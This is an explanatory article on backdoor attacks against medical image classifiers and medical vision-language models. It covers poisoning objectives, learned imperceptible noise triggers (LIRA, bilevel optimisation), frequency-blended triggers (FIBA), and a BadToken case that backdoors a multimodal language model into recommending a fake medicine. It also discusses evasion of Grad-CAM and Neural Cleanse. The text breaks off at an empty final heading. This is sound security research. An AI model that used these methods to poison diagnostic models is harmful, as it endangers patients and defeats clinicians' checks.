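# Learned, imperceptible noise triggers for backdoors in medical image classifiers

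## How a backdoor in a medical image classifier works

Medical image classifiers sort X-rays, CT scans or microscope slides into diagnostic categories. Most are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Someone who can tamper with the examples or the training process can plant a *backdoor*, which makes the classifier give one chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern, the *trigger*, but behave normally on ordinary images. Some triggers are visible, such as a small square of black pixels. Others are faint noise spread over the whole image, and an optimisation procedure chooses the value of every pixel.

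In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 labelled chest X-rays for training a classifier to sort them into "pneumonia" and "normal". An attacker adds the trigger to 300 of the pneumonia X-rays, changes their labels to "normal" and returns them to the training set. "Normal" is the *target class*, the answer the attacker wants for triggered images. The *poison rate*, the share of training images that carry both the trigger and the target label, is 300 in 10,000, or 3%.

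*Clean accuracy* is the share of unmodified images that the backdoored classifier labels correctly, and *attack success rate* is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class. Suppose the test set holds 500 normal X-rays and 500 with pneumonia. If the classifier labels 900 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. If the attacker then adds the trigger to the 500 pneumonia X-rays and the classifier labels 480 of them normal, the attack success rate is 96%.

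Researchers calculate the attack success rate over different sets of images. *Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021), a study of backdoors in chest X-ray classifiers, counts only images from outside the target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, covers the whole test set. The choice makes a large difference when there are few classes. If a test set has 500 normal and 500 pneumonia X-rays and the target class is "normal", a classifier that has no backdoor, ignores the trigger and gets 90% of each class right will label 450 normal and 50 pneumonia X-rays "normal". Its attack success rate is 50% over the whole set but 10% over the pneumonia images alone, so a reported 50% on a two-class task can mean that the trigger had no effect.

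### The training objective

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, usually millions of them, to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the classifier's answers are from the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the label in the data. This loss is about 0.01 when the probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats.

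Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *BAPLe*, an attack on medical models that match images with text, write the general form of backdoor training as a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_c \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda_p \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(B(x)),\,\eta(y)\big)$$

$f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its true label. $D_c$ is the clean part of the training set and $D_p$ is the poisoned part. The function $B$ adds the trigger to an image, $\eta$ replaces the true label with the target class, and the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_p$ set how much each part contributes to the loss. The left-hand sum is the ordinary training loss, and the right-hand sum is small only if the classifier labels the 300 tampered X-rays "normal".

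Both sums can be small at once because the network can detect a difference between the two sets of images. The lungs in the 300 tampered X-rays look like those in the other pneumonia cases, which are labelled "pneumonia", so only the trigger sets the tampered images apart. Gradient descent finds parameter changes that make the network respond to the trigger, because these changes lower the right-hand sum and barely change the left-hand one. If the attacker has only supplied data, the hospital's own engineers carry out this minimisation, unaware that their single loss over 10,000 labelled X-rays has two parts.

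### Why a test on clean images misses the backdoor

The hospital will naturally test the classifier's accuracy on X-rays held back from training. But this measures only how it classifies images without the trigger, which it has been trained to classify correctly. Two classifiers can therefore give the same results on every X-ray in the test set even if their results differ completely once the trigger is added.

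A triggered image is also unlikely to appear in the test set by chance. If one incoming X-ray in 100,000 carries the trigger, a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them about 99% of the time. Even if a few did appear, they would barely change the overall score. Nwadike and colleagues mixed triggered images into the test set of a backdoored chest X-ray model and measured AUROC, a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking of sick above healthy and 0.5 for guessing. With 0.1% or 1% of the test images triggered, the best AUROC during training stayed at about 0.85, about the same as for a model they trained on clean data. It fell to 0.76 only when 10% of the test images carried the trigger.

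Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a much stronger theoretical result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, and ask whether any test could protect the bank. Their construction builds a digital signature scheme into the model, so that a person with the secret key can change the model's answer by slightly altering any input. Anyone without the key who can only query the model would have to break the signature scheme to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. For certain simpler kinds of model, they also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to all the parameters and training data.

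The theorems cover backdoors designed around a cryptographic problem, so they don't prove that learned noise triggers are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning data will probably fail their standard for undetectability, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of such poisoning in the network's internal activity. But high accuracy on clean images is not evidence that a backdoor is absent, whether or not the backdoor relies on cryptography. A defender has to inspect something else, such as the training data, the parameters, or the network's response to deliberately chosen patterns.

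### How small a change is

A noise trigger is a grid of numbers $\delta$, one for each pixel, so that $B(x) = x + \delta$. When the trigger is learned, gradient descent adjusts $\delta$ too, and the minimisation above runs over $\delta$ as well as the model's parameters. Left alone, the procedure would make the noise as strong as it liked. A *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$, prevents this by capping the largest change to any single pixel:

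$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The quantity on the left is the L-infinity norm. Ordinary image files have 256 grey levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a common budget is 8/255, which lets a pixel at level 120 end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget applies to each pixel separately, so noise within it can alter every pixel in the X-ray. A black dot that replaces a single pixel at level 120 changes it by 120 levels, which is 15 times the budget.

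Papers on image triggers often add two scores of how close the altered image is to the original. The *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all pixels of the squared change, and puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means the altered image is closer to the original. A budget of 8/255 guarantees a PSNR of at least about 30 decibels, because even if every pixel moves by the full 8 levels, the mean squared error is only 64. If the changes are spread evenly between −8 and +8, the PSNR is about 35 decibels. Because PSNR averages the error over the whole image, a small mark that a reader could point to can score higher than noise a reader might miss. For example, a black square of 3 by 3 pixels on a mid-grey area of a 224-by-224 image scores about 44 decibels.

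The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) tries to come closer to what people see. It slides a small window over both images and compares, at each position, their average brightness ($\mu$), their contrast (the variance $\sigma^2$) and how far their light and dark parts line up (the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$):

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}$$

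The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ only keep the fraction stable where the image is nearly uniform. Identical images score 1, and the reported score is usually the average over all windows. Noise lowers the score most in smooth regions, where it supplies most of the variation, and least over ribs and other heavily textured areas. Neither score accounts for which part of the X-ray a diagnosis depends on or measures what a radiologist notices.

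### Classifiers that compare images with text

The classifier described so far is a network with one output per class. Several newer attacks instead target *medical vision-language models*, which have an image encoder $f_I$ and a text encoder $f_T$. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training on pairs of medical images and descriptions brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. CLIP established this design in 2021 with ordinary photographs and captions, and MedCLIP applies it to chest X-rays.

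To classify with such a model, one writes a sentence for each class, say "a chest X-ray of pneumonia" and "a chest X-ray of a normal lung", and turns each sentence $t_i$ into a vector. The predicted class $\hat{y}$ is the one whose text vector points most nearly in the same direction as the image vector:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \mathrm{sim}\big(f_I(x),\, f_T(t_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

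The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The classifier picks the sentence with the higher score, so it labels an X-ray as pneumonia if the X-ray scores 0.31 against the pneumonia sentence and 0.27 against the normal one. A trigger can change the answer to normal by turning the image vector far enough to reverse that 0.04 gap, without making the X-ray resemble a healthy one in general.

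The wording of the sentences can affect the result considerably, and finding good wordings by hand is tedious. *Prompt learning* replaces the handwritten words in front of the class name with a few vectors $p$. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors on a small labelled set while both encoders stay frozen. In the BAPLe experiments, the adjustable part was 0.1% of the model's parameters. The method is useful to hospitals with few labelled images, and it produces a tiny file that they can share and load into a copy of the model.

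Frozen encoders limit what a backdoor attacker can do. Learning a prompt moves the text vectors, and with them the borders between classes, but it doesn't change the image vector of any X-ray, with or without the noise. So an attacker who works through the prompt cannot teach the image encoder to respond to a pattern it used to ignore. The noise itself has to move the image vector, and the prompt can only place the borders so that this movement crosses them. In the objective above, $\theta$ drops out and the attacker minimises over $p$ and $\delta$.

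### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Noise that changes a classifier's answer does not prove that the model has a backdoor. Neural networks that nobody has tampered with also make mistakes on inputs with small, carefully computed changes. Such an input is called an *adversarial example*. To make one, an attacker needs the finished model, enough queries to it, or a similar model to practise on, but not access to the training. To create a backdoor, an attacker must change the model itself. Attackers usually do this through the training data, the training process or a later adaptation, but Abbasi and colleagues also describe attackers who edit the parameters of a finished model, or flip bits of them in the memory of the machine that runs it.

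To check whether a change to an image is a backdoor trigger, researchers make the same change to images given to a clean model. If a black square makes only the tampered classifier label X-rays "normal", it is a backdoor trigger. Learned noise is harder to categorize because gradient descent can also find a *universal adversarial perturbation*, a single noise pattern that fools a clean model on many images.

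### Who could plant one, and what they need later

A supplier of training data has the least control. Nwadike and colleagues assume an attacker who adds images to the training set but has no further part in the process and doesn't know how long training will run, its settings or most of the preprocessing. They suggest a financial motive, since insurers, practitioners and companies seeking approval for a drug or device can all gain from an altered diagnosis. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, lists people whose ordinary jobs would let them add such images, including radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators. Abtahi also argues that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough whatever the size of the dataset. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from laboratory benchmarks, which for image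 classifiers were largely standard sets of everyday photographs. A data supplier also cannot adjust the noise while the hospital's model trains, and would have to finalize it in advance, perhaps using a substitute model.

A company that does the training controls everything in the objective, including $\delta$. Hanif and colleagues describe a prompt-tuning service that takes a few labelled images from a hospital and returns a custom prompt. The hospital's data can be clean, since the service does the poisoning.

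The hospital may also never deal with the attacker. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) considers backdoored prompts uploaded to a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Whole models carry the same risk, and Abbasi and colleagues cite attacks in which classifiers built on a tampered image encoder inherited its backdoor.

The backdoor is of no use to the attacker until a triggered image reaches the classifier, which requires access a second time. Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker can add the trigger at the time of use. *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data*, a study of CT, is more specific and places the attacker inside the scanner or on the connection that carries its data. The insiders in Abtahi's analysis cannot alter images on their way to a deployed model, so their attack works only if the trigger occurs naturally, as when the model errs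 on patients from one demographic group. Learned noise does not occur naturally, so someone has to add it to the right patient's scan before the classifier runs.

This second requirement seems to be the weakest point in the threat as researchers usually present it. An attacker who can alter a scan in transit could also swap it for another patient's or compute an adversarial example. The backdoor is more convenient than these because the pattern is ready in advance, works on any patient's scan, and can be used without a copy of the model.

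Model owners can also plant backdoors for legitimate purposes. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prove who owns a medical segmentation model, which outlines organs or lesions rather than assigning a diagnosis. The trigger leaves the outline unchanged but slightly shifts the model's confidence, so that a standard explanation tool produces a readable QR code.

A brief search of the web, the news and PubMed found no reliable report of a backdoor in a working clinical system. The search did not cover incident databases or regulators' files. Abtahi labels the attack scenarios in the paper as projections, "not documented incidents", and repeated in an interview, Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), that the cases are hypothetical. The lack of reports is only weak reassurance, since a backdoor that passes every routine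 test would leave little to report. Abtahi estimates that discovery would commonly take 6 to 12 months, but this is based on expert judgement, and there is no actual case to check it against.

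## Triggers designed by hand: pixel patches and blended frequencies

In early backdoor attacks on image classifiers, researchers chose a trigger before training and never adjusted it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, added either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits. They first checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so that none would set off the backdoor. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of digits with the trigger. They then added stickers the size of a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs, and a second network labelled over 90% of them as speed-limit signs.

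A bright pixel or a yellow square has no natural connection to a speed limit, so the networks had to learn one. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger.

### Black pixels on chest X-rays

Nwadike and colleagues applied the patch to medical images, using a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases. Their trigger was a black square between 1×1 and 4×4 pixels. They pasted it onto 40% of the training images and relabeled those images as having the target disease and none of the other 13. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from four different random starting points.

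An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so the network gives each disease its own probability. The attack success rate therefore depends on the threshold for counting a success. Nwadike and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the target disease's probability reached 0.6, and repeated the count with a threshold of 0.9. They measured both rates after every pass through the training data, or *epoch*, and reported the best and worst epochs.

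In the best epoch, squares of every size, even a single pixel, succeeded at least 99.7% of the time at both thresholds. But the control with clean data reached 57% at the 0.6 threshold and 27% at 0.9, varying widely between runs, so the stricter threshold is more informative.

The attack's worst epoch matters too, because an attacker who only supplies data cannot choose when the hospital stops training. Worst-epoch success rose sharply once the square reached 3×3 pixels. With the single pixel, the network's AUROC for the true diseases on triggered X-rays reached 0.82 in one epoch, as high as its best score on clean ones, so the pixel seems to have had little effect at that point. With the 3×3 square, this AUROC never rose above about 0.70.

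The position of the square made little difference, apparently because the network had learned to detect it anywhere in the image. At the 0.6 threshold, the worst-epoch success rate was 99% when the square was always in the centre and 96% when it was placed at random. At 0.9, the rates were 67% and 90%, but the result for the central square varied so much between runs that the gap may be due to chance.

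The poison rate is the least realistic part of the study. It requires altering tens of thousands of X-rays and giving them all the same single diagnosis, which anyone who counted the labels would probably notice. The study shows that a tiny patch can work on X-rays, but not that an attacker could succeed with so small a patch while also altering only a modest number of images.

Nwadike and colleagues also examined the network with Grad-CAM, a tool that colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's answer. On a clean X-ray, the colour centred on the lungs. On the triggered version, it shifted towards the breastbone, where the square was. A map from a middle layer of the network showed the square's position more precisely, especially early in training. The researchers suggest that radiologists could use such maps to question a strange prediction. They acknowledge that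 they did not test a trigger placed where Grad-CAM would already colour a real sign of disease.

### Blending frequencies: FIBA

A trigger that covers the whole image leaves no single spot for a heat map to highlight. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) slightly warps every triggered image with the same smooth, randomly drawn distortion. In the paper's inspection test, people misjudged 39% of the warped images, compared with at most 9% for four older kinds of trigger.

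Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, designed a whole-image trigger for medical pictures. They started from the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves produce broad shading, and high-frequency waves produce fine detail. For an image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the transform is

$$F(x)(m,n)=\sum_{h,w} x(h,w)\,e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{h}{H}m+\frac{w}{W}n\right)}$$

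Here $x(h,w)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $h$ and column $w$, the numbers $m$ and $n$ identify a wave, and $j$ is the square root of −1. The result for each wave is a complex number. Its size is the wave's *amplitude* $A$, or strength, and its angle is its *phase* $P$, which determines where the light and dark bands fall.

The attacker picks one unrelated photograph $x^t$ and uses it for every patient. After transforming both pictures, the attacker blends the low-frequency amplitudes, keeps the patient's phase and transforms back:

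$$A' = \big[(1-\alpha)A_x+\alpha A_{x^t}\big]M + A_x(1-M), \qquad B(x)=F^{-1}(A',P_x)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for low frequencies and 0 for others. The parameter $\beta$ controls the size of the low-frequency region, and Feng and colleagues used 0.10 throughout, which selects about 4% of the waves. The blending ratio $\alpha$ was 0.15 for skin and endoscopy images and 0.20 for CT. If a selected wave has amplitude 1,000 in the patient's image and 2,000 in the photograph, a ratio of 0.15 gives it a new amplitude of 0.85 × 1,000 + 0.15 × 2,000 = 1,150.

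Keeping the phase preserves the anatomy because phase determines where edges appear. The border of a kidney looks sharp because many waves change from dark to light at the same place. Changing a wave's amplitude makes its contribution stronger or weaker but doesn't move it. *Domain-invariant Feature Exploration for Domain Generalization* (2022) traces this observation to work by Oppenheim and colleagues in 1979 and 1981. Experiments in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021) support it for neural networks, since those that learned from amplitude alone did much worse in almost every case. Networks that learned from phase alone also lost some accuracy, so amplitude carries some usable information.

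Almost the same operation has benign uses. *Frequency-Based Federated Domain Generalization for Polyp Segmentation* (2024) mixes low-frequency amplitudes between medical image sources and leaves the phase unchanged, so that a model performs better on images from a new source.

FIBA preserves outlines, but it changes grey levels, which a doctor might also need. In CT, grey levels represent how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. The formula also has no perturbation budget. Stronger blending made the attack more successful, but Feng and colleagues stopped at $\alpha = 0.2$ because they noticed abnormal shading in CT images above that value.

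Another problem with the first version was that other photographs also set off the backdoor. When Feng and colleagues blended in different everyday photographs, the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. To prevent this, they added correctly labelled training images blended with 1,000 other photographs. The success rate with photographs other than the intended one then fell to 7%, while the rate with the intended one fell by only 0.36 percentage points.

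Feng and colleagues compared FIBA with three other hand-designed triggers on three kinds of task. The figures are attack success rates:

| Task | White patch | Faint overlay of another picture | Warping | FIBA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifying skin lesions | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Outlining kidney tumours in CT | 59.0% | 67.6% | 21.7% | 71.4% |
| Detecting artefacts in endoscopy | 10.5% | 16.3% | 10.6% | 16.6% |

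The classification test used 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic categories, with a poison rate of 10%. The target class was actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage. FIBA's clean accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.2% for a network without a backdoor. A plain white square worked just as well, so FIBA's advantage here must be that people or defences are less likely to notice it.

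For the CT segmentation task, Feng and colleagues used scans from 210 cases and a 30% poison rate, and tried to make the network label tumours as healthy kidney. The success rate is the share of tumour pixels that it labelled this way. They also measured the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas as a share of their combined area. The trigger reduced this from 54.5% to 21.0%, while the score for the kidney stayed near 93%.

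Part of the 71.4% is probably ordinary error, since even the network without a backdoor scored only 56.2% for tumours. The warping attack barely changed the predicted tumours but still reached a 21.7% success rate, which suggests how large that part might be. FIBA's lead over the faint overlay is smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead over warping is much more convincing, and Feng and colleagues attribute it to the phase, because warping shifts pixels relative to the labels while FIBA leaves them in place.

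FIBA worked poorly on endoscopy images. On a set of 2,147 video frames, with a poison rate of 20%, it was supposed to make the network mistake image artefacts for surgical instruments, but succeeded for only about one artefact in six. That was still narrowly the best score of the four attacks tested.

FIBA did better against defences. Its Grad-CAM maps looked like those of a clean model, without the spot that a patch produces. Feng and colleagues also deleted neurons that clean images hardly activate. The white patch's success rate fell below 10% after they deleted 40% of the neurons, but FIBA's was still above 90% after they deleted 80%. Neural Cleanse, an early form of *trigger inversion*, searches for a small patch that sends many images to one class. It flagged the white patch with a score of 2.56, above its threshold of 2, and missed FIBA at 1.26. But it also missed the faint overlay,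 which is easier to see than FIBA's trigger, so a low score is not evidence that a trigger is invisible to people.

### A visible marker that looks normal

A visible trigger can also escape suspicion. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) attacked multimodal large language models, which describe images and answer questions about them in free text. In their medical experiment, the trigger was the letter "L" that commonly marks the patient's left side on an X-ray. The backdoored model was supposed to describe the X-ray as usual and then add a sentence recommending a medicine with the made-up name "badtoken".

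Yuan and colleagues built the training set from 2,000 chest X-rays with descriptions written by GPT-4, and tested the backdoored model on 50 images. It added the sentence for 98% of the triggered images and 2% of the clean ones. A model without the backdoor never added it. They attribute the false activation to the difficulty of picking out the marker against an X-ray background.

That 2% is one image out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a small fraction of 1% to about 11%. If it were 2%, a hospital that ran 10,000 ordinary X-rays through the model would get about 200 reports recommending the medicine, and someone would surely ask why. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many of their clean images already had a side marker, so we can't tell from the experiment how often a real marker would set off the backdoor. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a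 corner that was always dark.

A radiologist can see the "L" but has no reason to find it odd, whereas faint noise has to go unnoticed. The perturbation budget, PSNR and SSIM measure something relevant to whether noise is noticed, but they are of little use for judging the "L", which may change some pixels by well over 100 grey levels. The "L" is inconspicuous if it looks like the markers that the hospital normally uses. But the more closely it resembles them, the more likely an ordinary X-ray is to set off the backdoor. Learned noise should have less of this problem, because an ordinary image is very unlikely to contain the same pattern by chance.

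### What a fixed pattern leaves to chance

The choice of photograph hardly mattered in FIBA. Feng and colleagues tried a grey picture, a picture of an animal and a picture of a person on the skin images, and the attack success rate stayed between 99.2% and 99.7%. Training on the poisoned images adapted the network to whichever pattern was used, so the pattern did not have to suit the network.

A frozen image encoder cannot adapt in this way. Yuan and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs, using a small logo as the trigger. Freezing the encoder reduced the success rate from 98% to 26% for a backdoor that replaced "dog" with "cat", and from 100% to 48% for one that added a web address to the answer.

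Faint patterns are hard to use as triggers even when the encoder can change. Yuan and colleagues replaced the logo with fixed noise at a budget of 16/255, twice the common 8/255. The dog-to-cat backdoor worked on 80% of triggered images but also activated on 56% of clean ones, compared with 98% and 1% for the logo. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model cannot effectively pick up noise that covers the whole image. The noise was also not fitted to the model, which may have contributed.

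A simple approximation shows how much fitting could help. Suppose $g_i$ is the amount by which the target class's score rises when pixel $i$ gets slightly brighter. A faint pattern $\delta$ then changes the score by about

$$\sum_i g_i\delta_i \;\le\; \epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

The pattern reaches the upper limit if it brightens every pixel with a positive $g_i$ by the full budget $\epsilon$ and darkens every pixel with a negative $g_i$ by the same amount. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is only $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. For a 224-by-224 greyscale image in which every pixel matters equally, the fitted pattern has 224 times the effect of a typical random one, although both change every pixel by the same number of grey levels.

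The advantage is smaller in practice because networks are not linear and a single trigger has to work on many patients. But an attacker who chooses the pattern without using the model loses most of that advantage, and has to make up for it with a more visible trigger or more retraining.

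## Learning the trigger on ordinary photographs: LIRA and BadCLIP

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to fit a faint trigger to a network. Li and colleagues started with a network already trained on ordinary images. The network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the neurons in its second-to-last layer, so they picked the neuron with the largest weight for the target class. Noise that strongly activates this neuron should push the network towards that class.

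To find such noise, they fed a random Gaussian pattern $\delta_0$ into the network as if it were an image, and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise

$$a\,\big\|A(\delta)-10\,A(\delta_0)\big\|_2+b\,\|\delta\|_p$$

$A(\delta)$ is the neuron's activation. The left term is smallest when the activation reaches ten times its starting value, and the right term when the noise is weak. Li and colleagues tried three ways of measuring the noise, including the L-infinity norm and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

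Stronger noise activates the neuron more, so the two terms conflict. Li and colleagues therefore first spent up to 2,000 steps mainly amplifying the neuron, then cut the weight $a$ to about 0.001 and shrank the noise until its norm fell to a chosen limit. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest pixel change, so in that version gradient descent kept correcting one pixel at a time and oscillated between two poor solutions. Li and colleagues replaced the norm with a penalty on every pixel above a ceiling, and lowered the ceiling by 10% whenever all the pixels were below it.

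After finishing the noise, they retrained the network on poisoned data, and five epochs were enough at a poison rate of 5%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, every L2 trigger they tested succeeded more than 90% of the time. On German road signs, the success rate passed 80% only when the trigger's L2 norm exceeded 9, near the top of the range they tried.

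Li and colleagues wrote the attack as a nested problem, in which the attacker chooses the trigger while accounting for how retraining will change the network. But their procedure fits the noise only once, to the network before retraining, and optimises it by itself rather than on top of photographs. An attacker who controls the training can do better by adjusting the noise and the network together.

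### A two-pixel example

Imagine photographs with only two pixels, whose grey levels are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a classifier that computes

$$z=0.2\,x_1-0.1\,x_2-15$$

The classifier outputs "cat" if $z$ is positive and "dog" if $z$ is negative, and the probability it assigns to "cat" is $P=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A photograph of a dog with grey levels (120, 100) has $z=-1$, so $P$ is about 27%. If the attacker's target class is "cat", the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or about 1.31.

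The gradient says how this loss changes as each pixel gets brighter:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}=-(1-P)\,(0.2,\,-0.1)=(-0.146,\;0.073)$$

Gradient descent moves the noise in the opposite direction. With a step size of 100, the noise goes from (0, 0) to (14.6, −7.3). If the perturbation budget is 8 grey levels, 14.6 is too large. *Clipping* replaces any value above 8 with 8 and any value below −8 with −8, which gives (8, −7.3). The photograph's grey levels become (128, 92.7), $z$ rises to 1.33 and the probability of "cat" rises to 79%, compared with 93% without clipping. A second step, followed by clipping, gives (8, −8), the strongest pattern that this budget allows against this classifier.

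The same pattern may fail on another photograph. A second photograph of a dog, at (90, 70), starts with $z=-4$. The noise raises $z$ by 2.4 to $-1.6$, so the classifier still outputs "dog". Computing separate noise for this photograph would not help, because the gradient of a linear classifier points the same way for every image. In a deep network the direction varies between images, so noise made for one image can change the output more than a shared pattern can.

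An attacker who controls training can also change the classifier, for example to

$$z=0.2\,x_1-0.2\,x_2-5$$

Both dogs now have $z=-1$ without the noise and $z=2.2$ with it. A cat at (140, 80) scored 5 under the old classifier and 7 under the new one. The answers on all three clean photographs have not changed, but the trigger now works on both dogs.

### LIRA: a noise generator trained with the classifier

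In 2021, Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA*, applied this idea to deep networks. They replaced the single noise pattern with a second neural network, the *generator* $g_\xi$, which takes an image and produces noise for it:

$$T_\xi(x)=x+g_\xi(x),\qquad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The attacker has to find both the generator's parameters $\xi$ and the classifier's parameters $\theta$. In the notation used earlier for backdoor training, Doan and colleagues pose the problem as

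$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i \lambda_c L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda_p L\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*(\theta)}(x_i)),\eta(y_i)\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \xi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\xi\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)),\eta(y_i)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \|T_\xi(x)-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The second line defines the best generator for a given classifier. The first line specifies the classifier that does best on clean images and on images altered by its own best generator. Doan and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 and found that other choices changed which part of the loss fell first but not the final result.

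A minimisation that contains another minimisation is a *bilevel* problem. Solving it as written would mean training a new generator to completion for every small change to the classifier. Here, the clean loss does not depend on the generator and both lines minimise the same trigger loss, so the best classifier and generator are the pair that minimises the whole sum over $\theta$ and $\xi$ at once. The difficulty is in finding that pair by gradient descent.

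Nested optimisation matters more when the attacker can only supply data, because the victim's training then minimises a loss that the attacker did not choose. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, studied image encoders that learn without labels by giving similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture. They trained a stand-in for the victim's encoder on poisoned data for a few steps, then adjusted a noise generator for a few steps to bring triggered images closer to the target class, and repeated the cycle. They regularly restarted the encoder from new random parameters to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution.

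The attack by Sun and colleagues succeeded on 96% to 99.8% of triggered images from a 100-class photograph dataset, with a budget of 8/255 and a poison rate of 1%. The range covers three training methods, only one of which they had simulated. The best earlier trigger they tested, which was not optimised, reached 36% to 47%. The attacker in *IU* (2026) likewise knows nothing about the victim's model and fits the triggers using a public classifier.

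### One pattern per image

LIRA's generator takes the image as input, so the noise can differ between images. Defenders have a harder time reconstructing the trigger because there may be no single pattern to find. However, the attacker has to run the generator on each new image, whereas a shared pattern can simply be added to it.

LIRA's loss does not force the patterns to differ, however. A year earlier, in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) had trained a generator together with a classifier. They found that the generator produced the same trigger for every image unless they added a loss term that penalised similar outputs. They also trained the classifier to ignore a trigger made for a different image. On three image sets, the classifier correctly labelled 88% to 97% of images with such mismatched triggers. Doan and colleagues show magnified noise that varies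 between pictures, but do not report whether noise made for one picture works on another.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) had already described a trigger generator trained jointly with the target model, so the LIRA paper's claim that LIRA was the first attack to learn both the trigger function and the classifier needs qualifying. LIRA's contribution was to do this with very faint noise. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes LIRA's patterns as barely perceptible but likens those of the input-aware attack to the visible patches in BadNets.

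### Why LIRA needs a delay and a second stage

Doan and colleagues found that training was unstable when they updated the generator and the classifier in turn after every batch of images. Each change to the generator alters the poisoned images, the classifier then has to adapt, and training either takes longer or settles in a poor solution. For instance, if the trigger loss falls to nearly zero early on, the classifier may improve very slowly on clean images.

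LIRA compares the difficulty of training its generator and classifier together to that of training a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In both cases, training can fail when one network gets far ahead of the other. But the two networks in a generative adversarial network have opposite goals, whereas LIRA's generator and classifier both lower the trigger loss. The conflict in LIRA is between the trigger loss and the clean loss, because training adjusts the same classifier parameters to lower both.

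LIRA addresses this by delaying changes to the poisoned images. For one epoch, the classifier trains on clean images and on poisoned images from a fixed version of the generator. Meanwhile, LIRA trains a copy of the generator. For each batch, it computes a provisional classifier update using noise from the copy, adjusts the copy to lower the trigger loss on the provisionally updated classifier, and then discards the provisional update. At the end of the epoch, the copy replaces the fixed version and the cycle repeats.

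This first stage lasts 50 epochs. It is enough by itself on handwritten digits, where the backdoored classifier matches an ordinary one on clean images after several epochs. On the other three image sets, the classifier does not reach normal clean accuracy. Doan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, since an ordinary classifier learns the digits in two or three epochs but needs several hundred for the others. They therefore add a second stage, in which they freeze the generator and train only the classifier, on clean and triggered images, for the remaining epochs. They describe both failures but give no accuracy figures for training without the delay or without the second stage, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

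### What LIRA achieved

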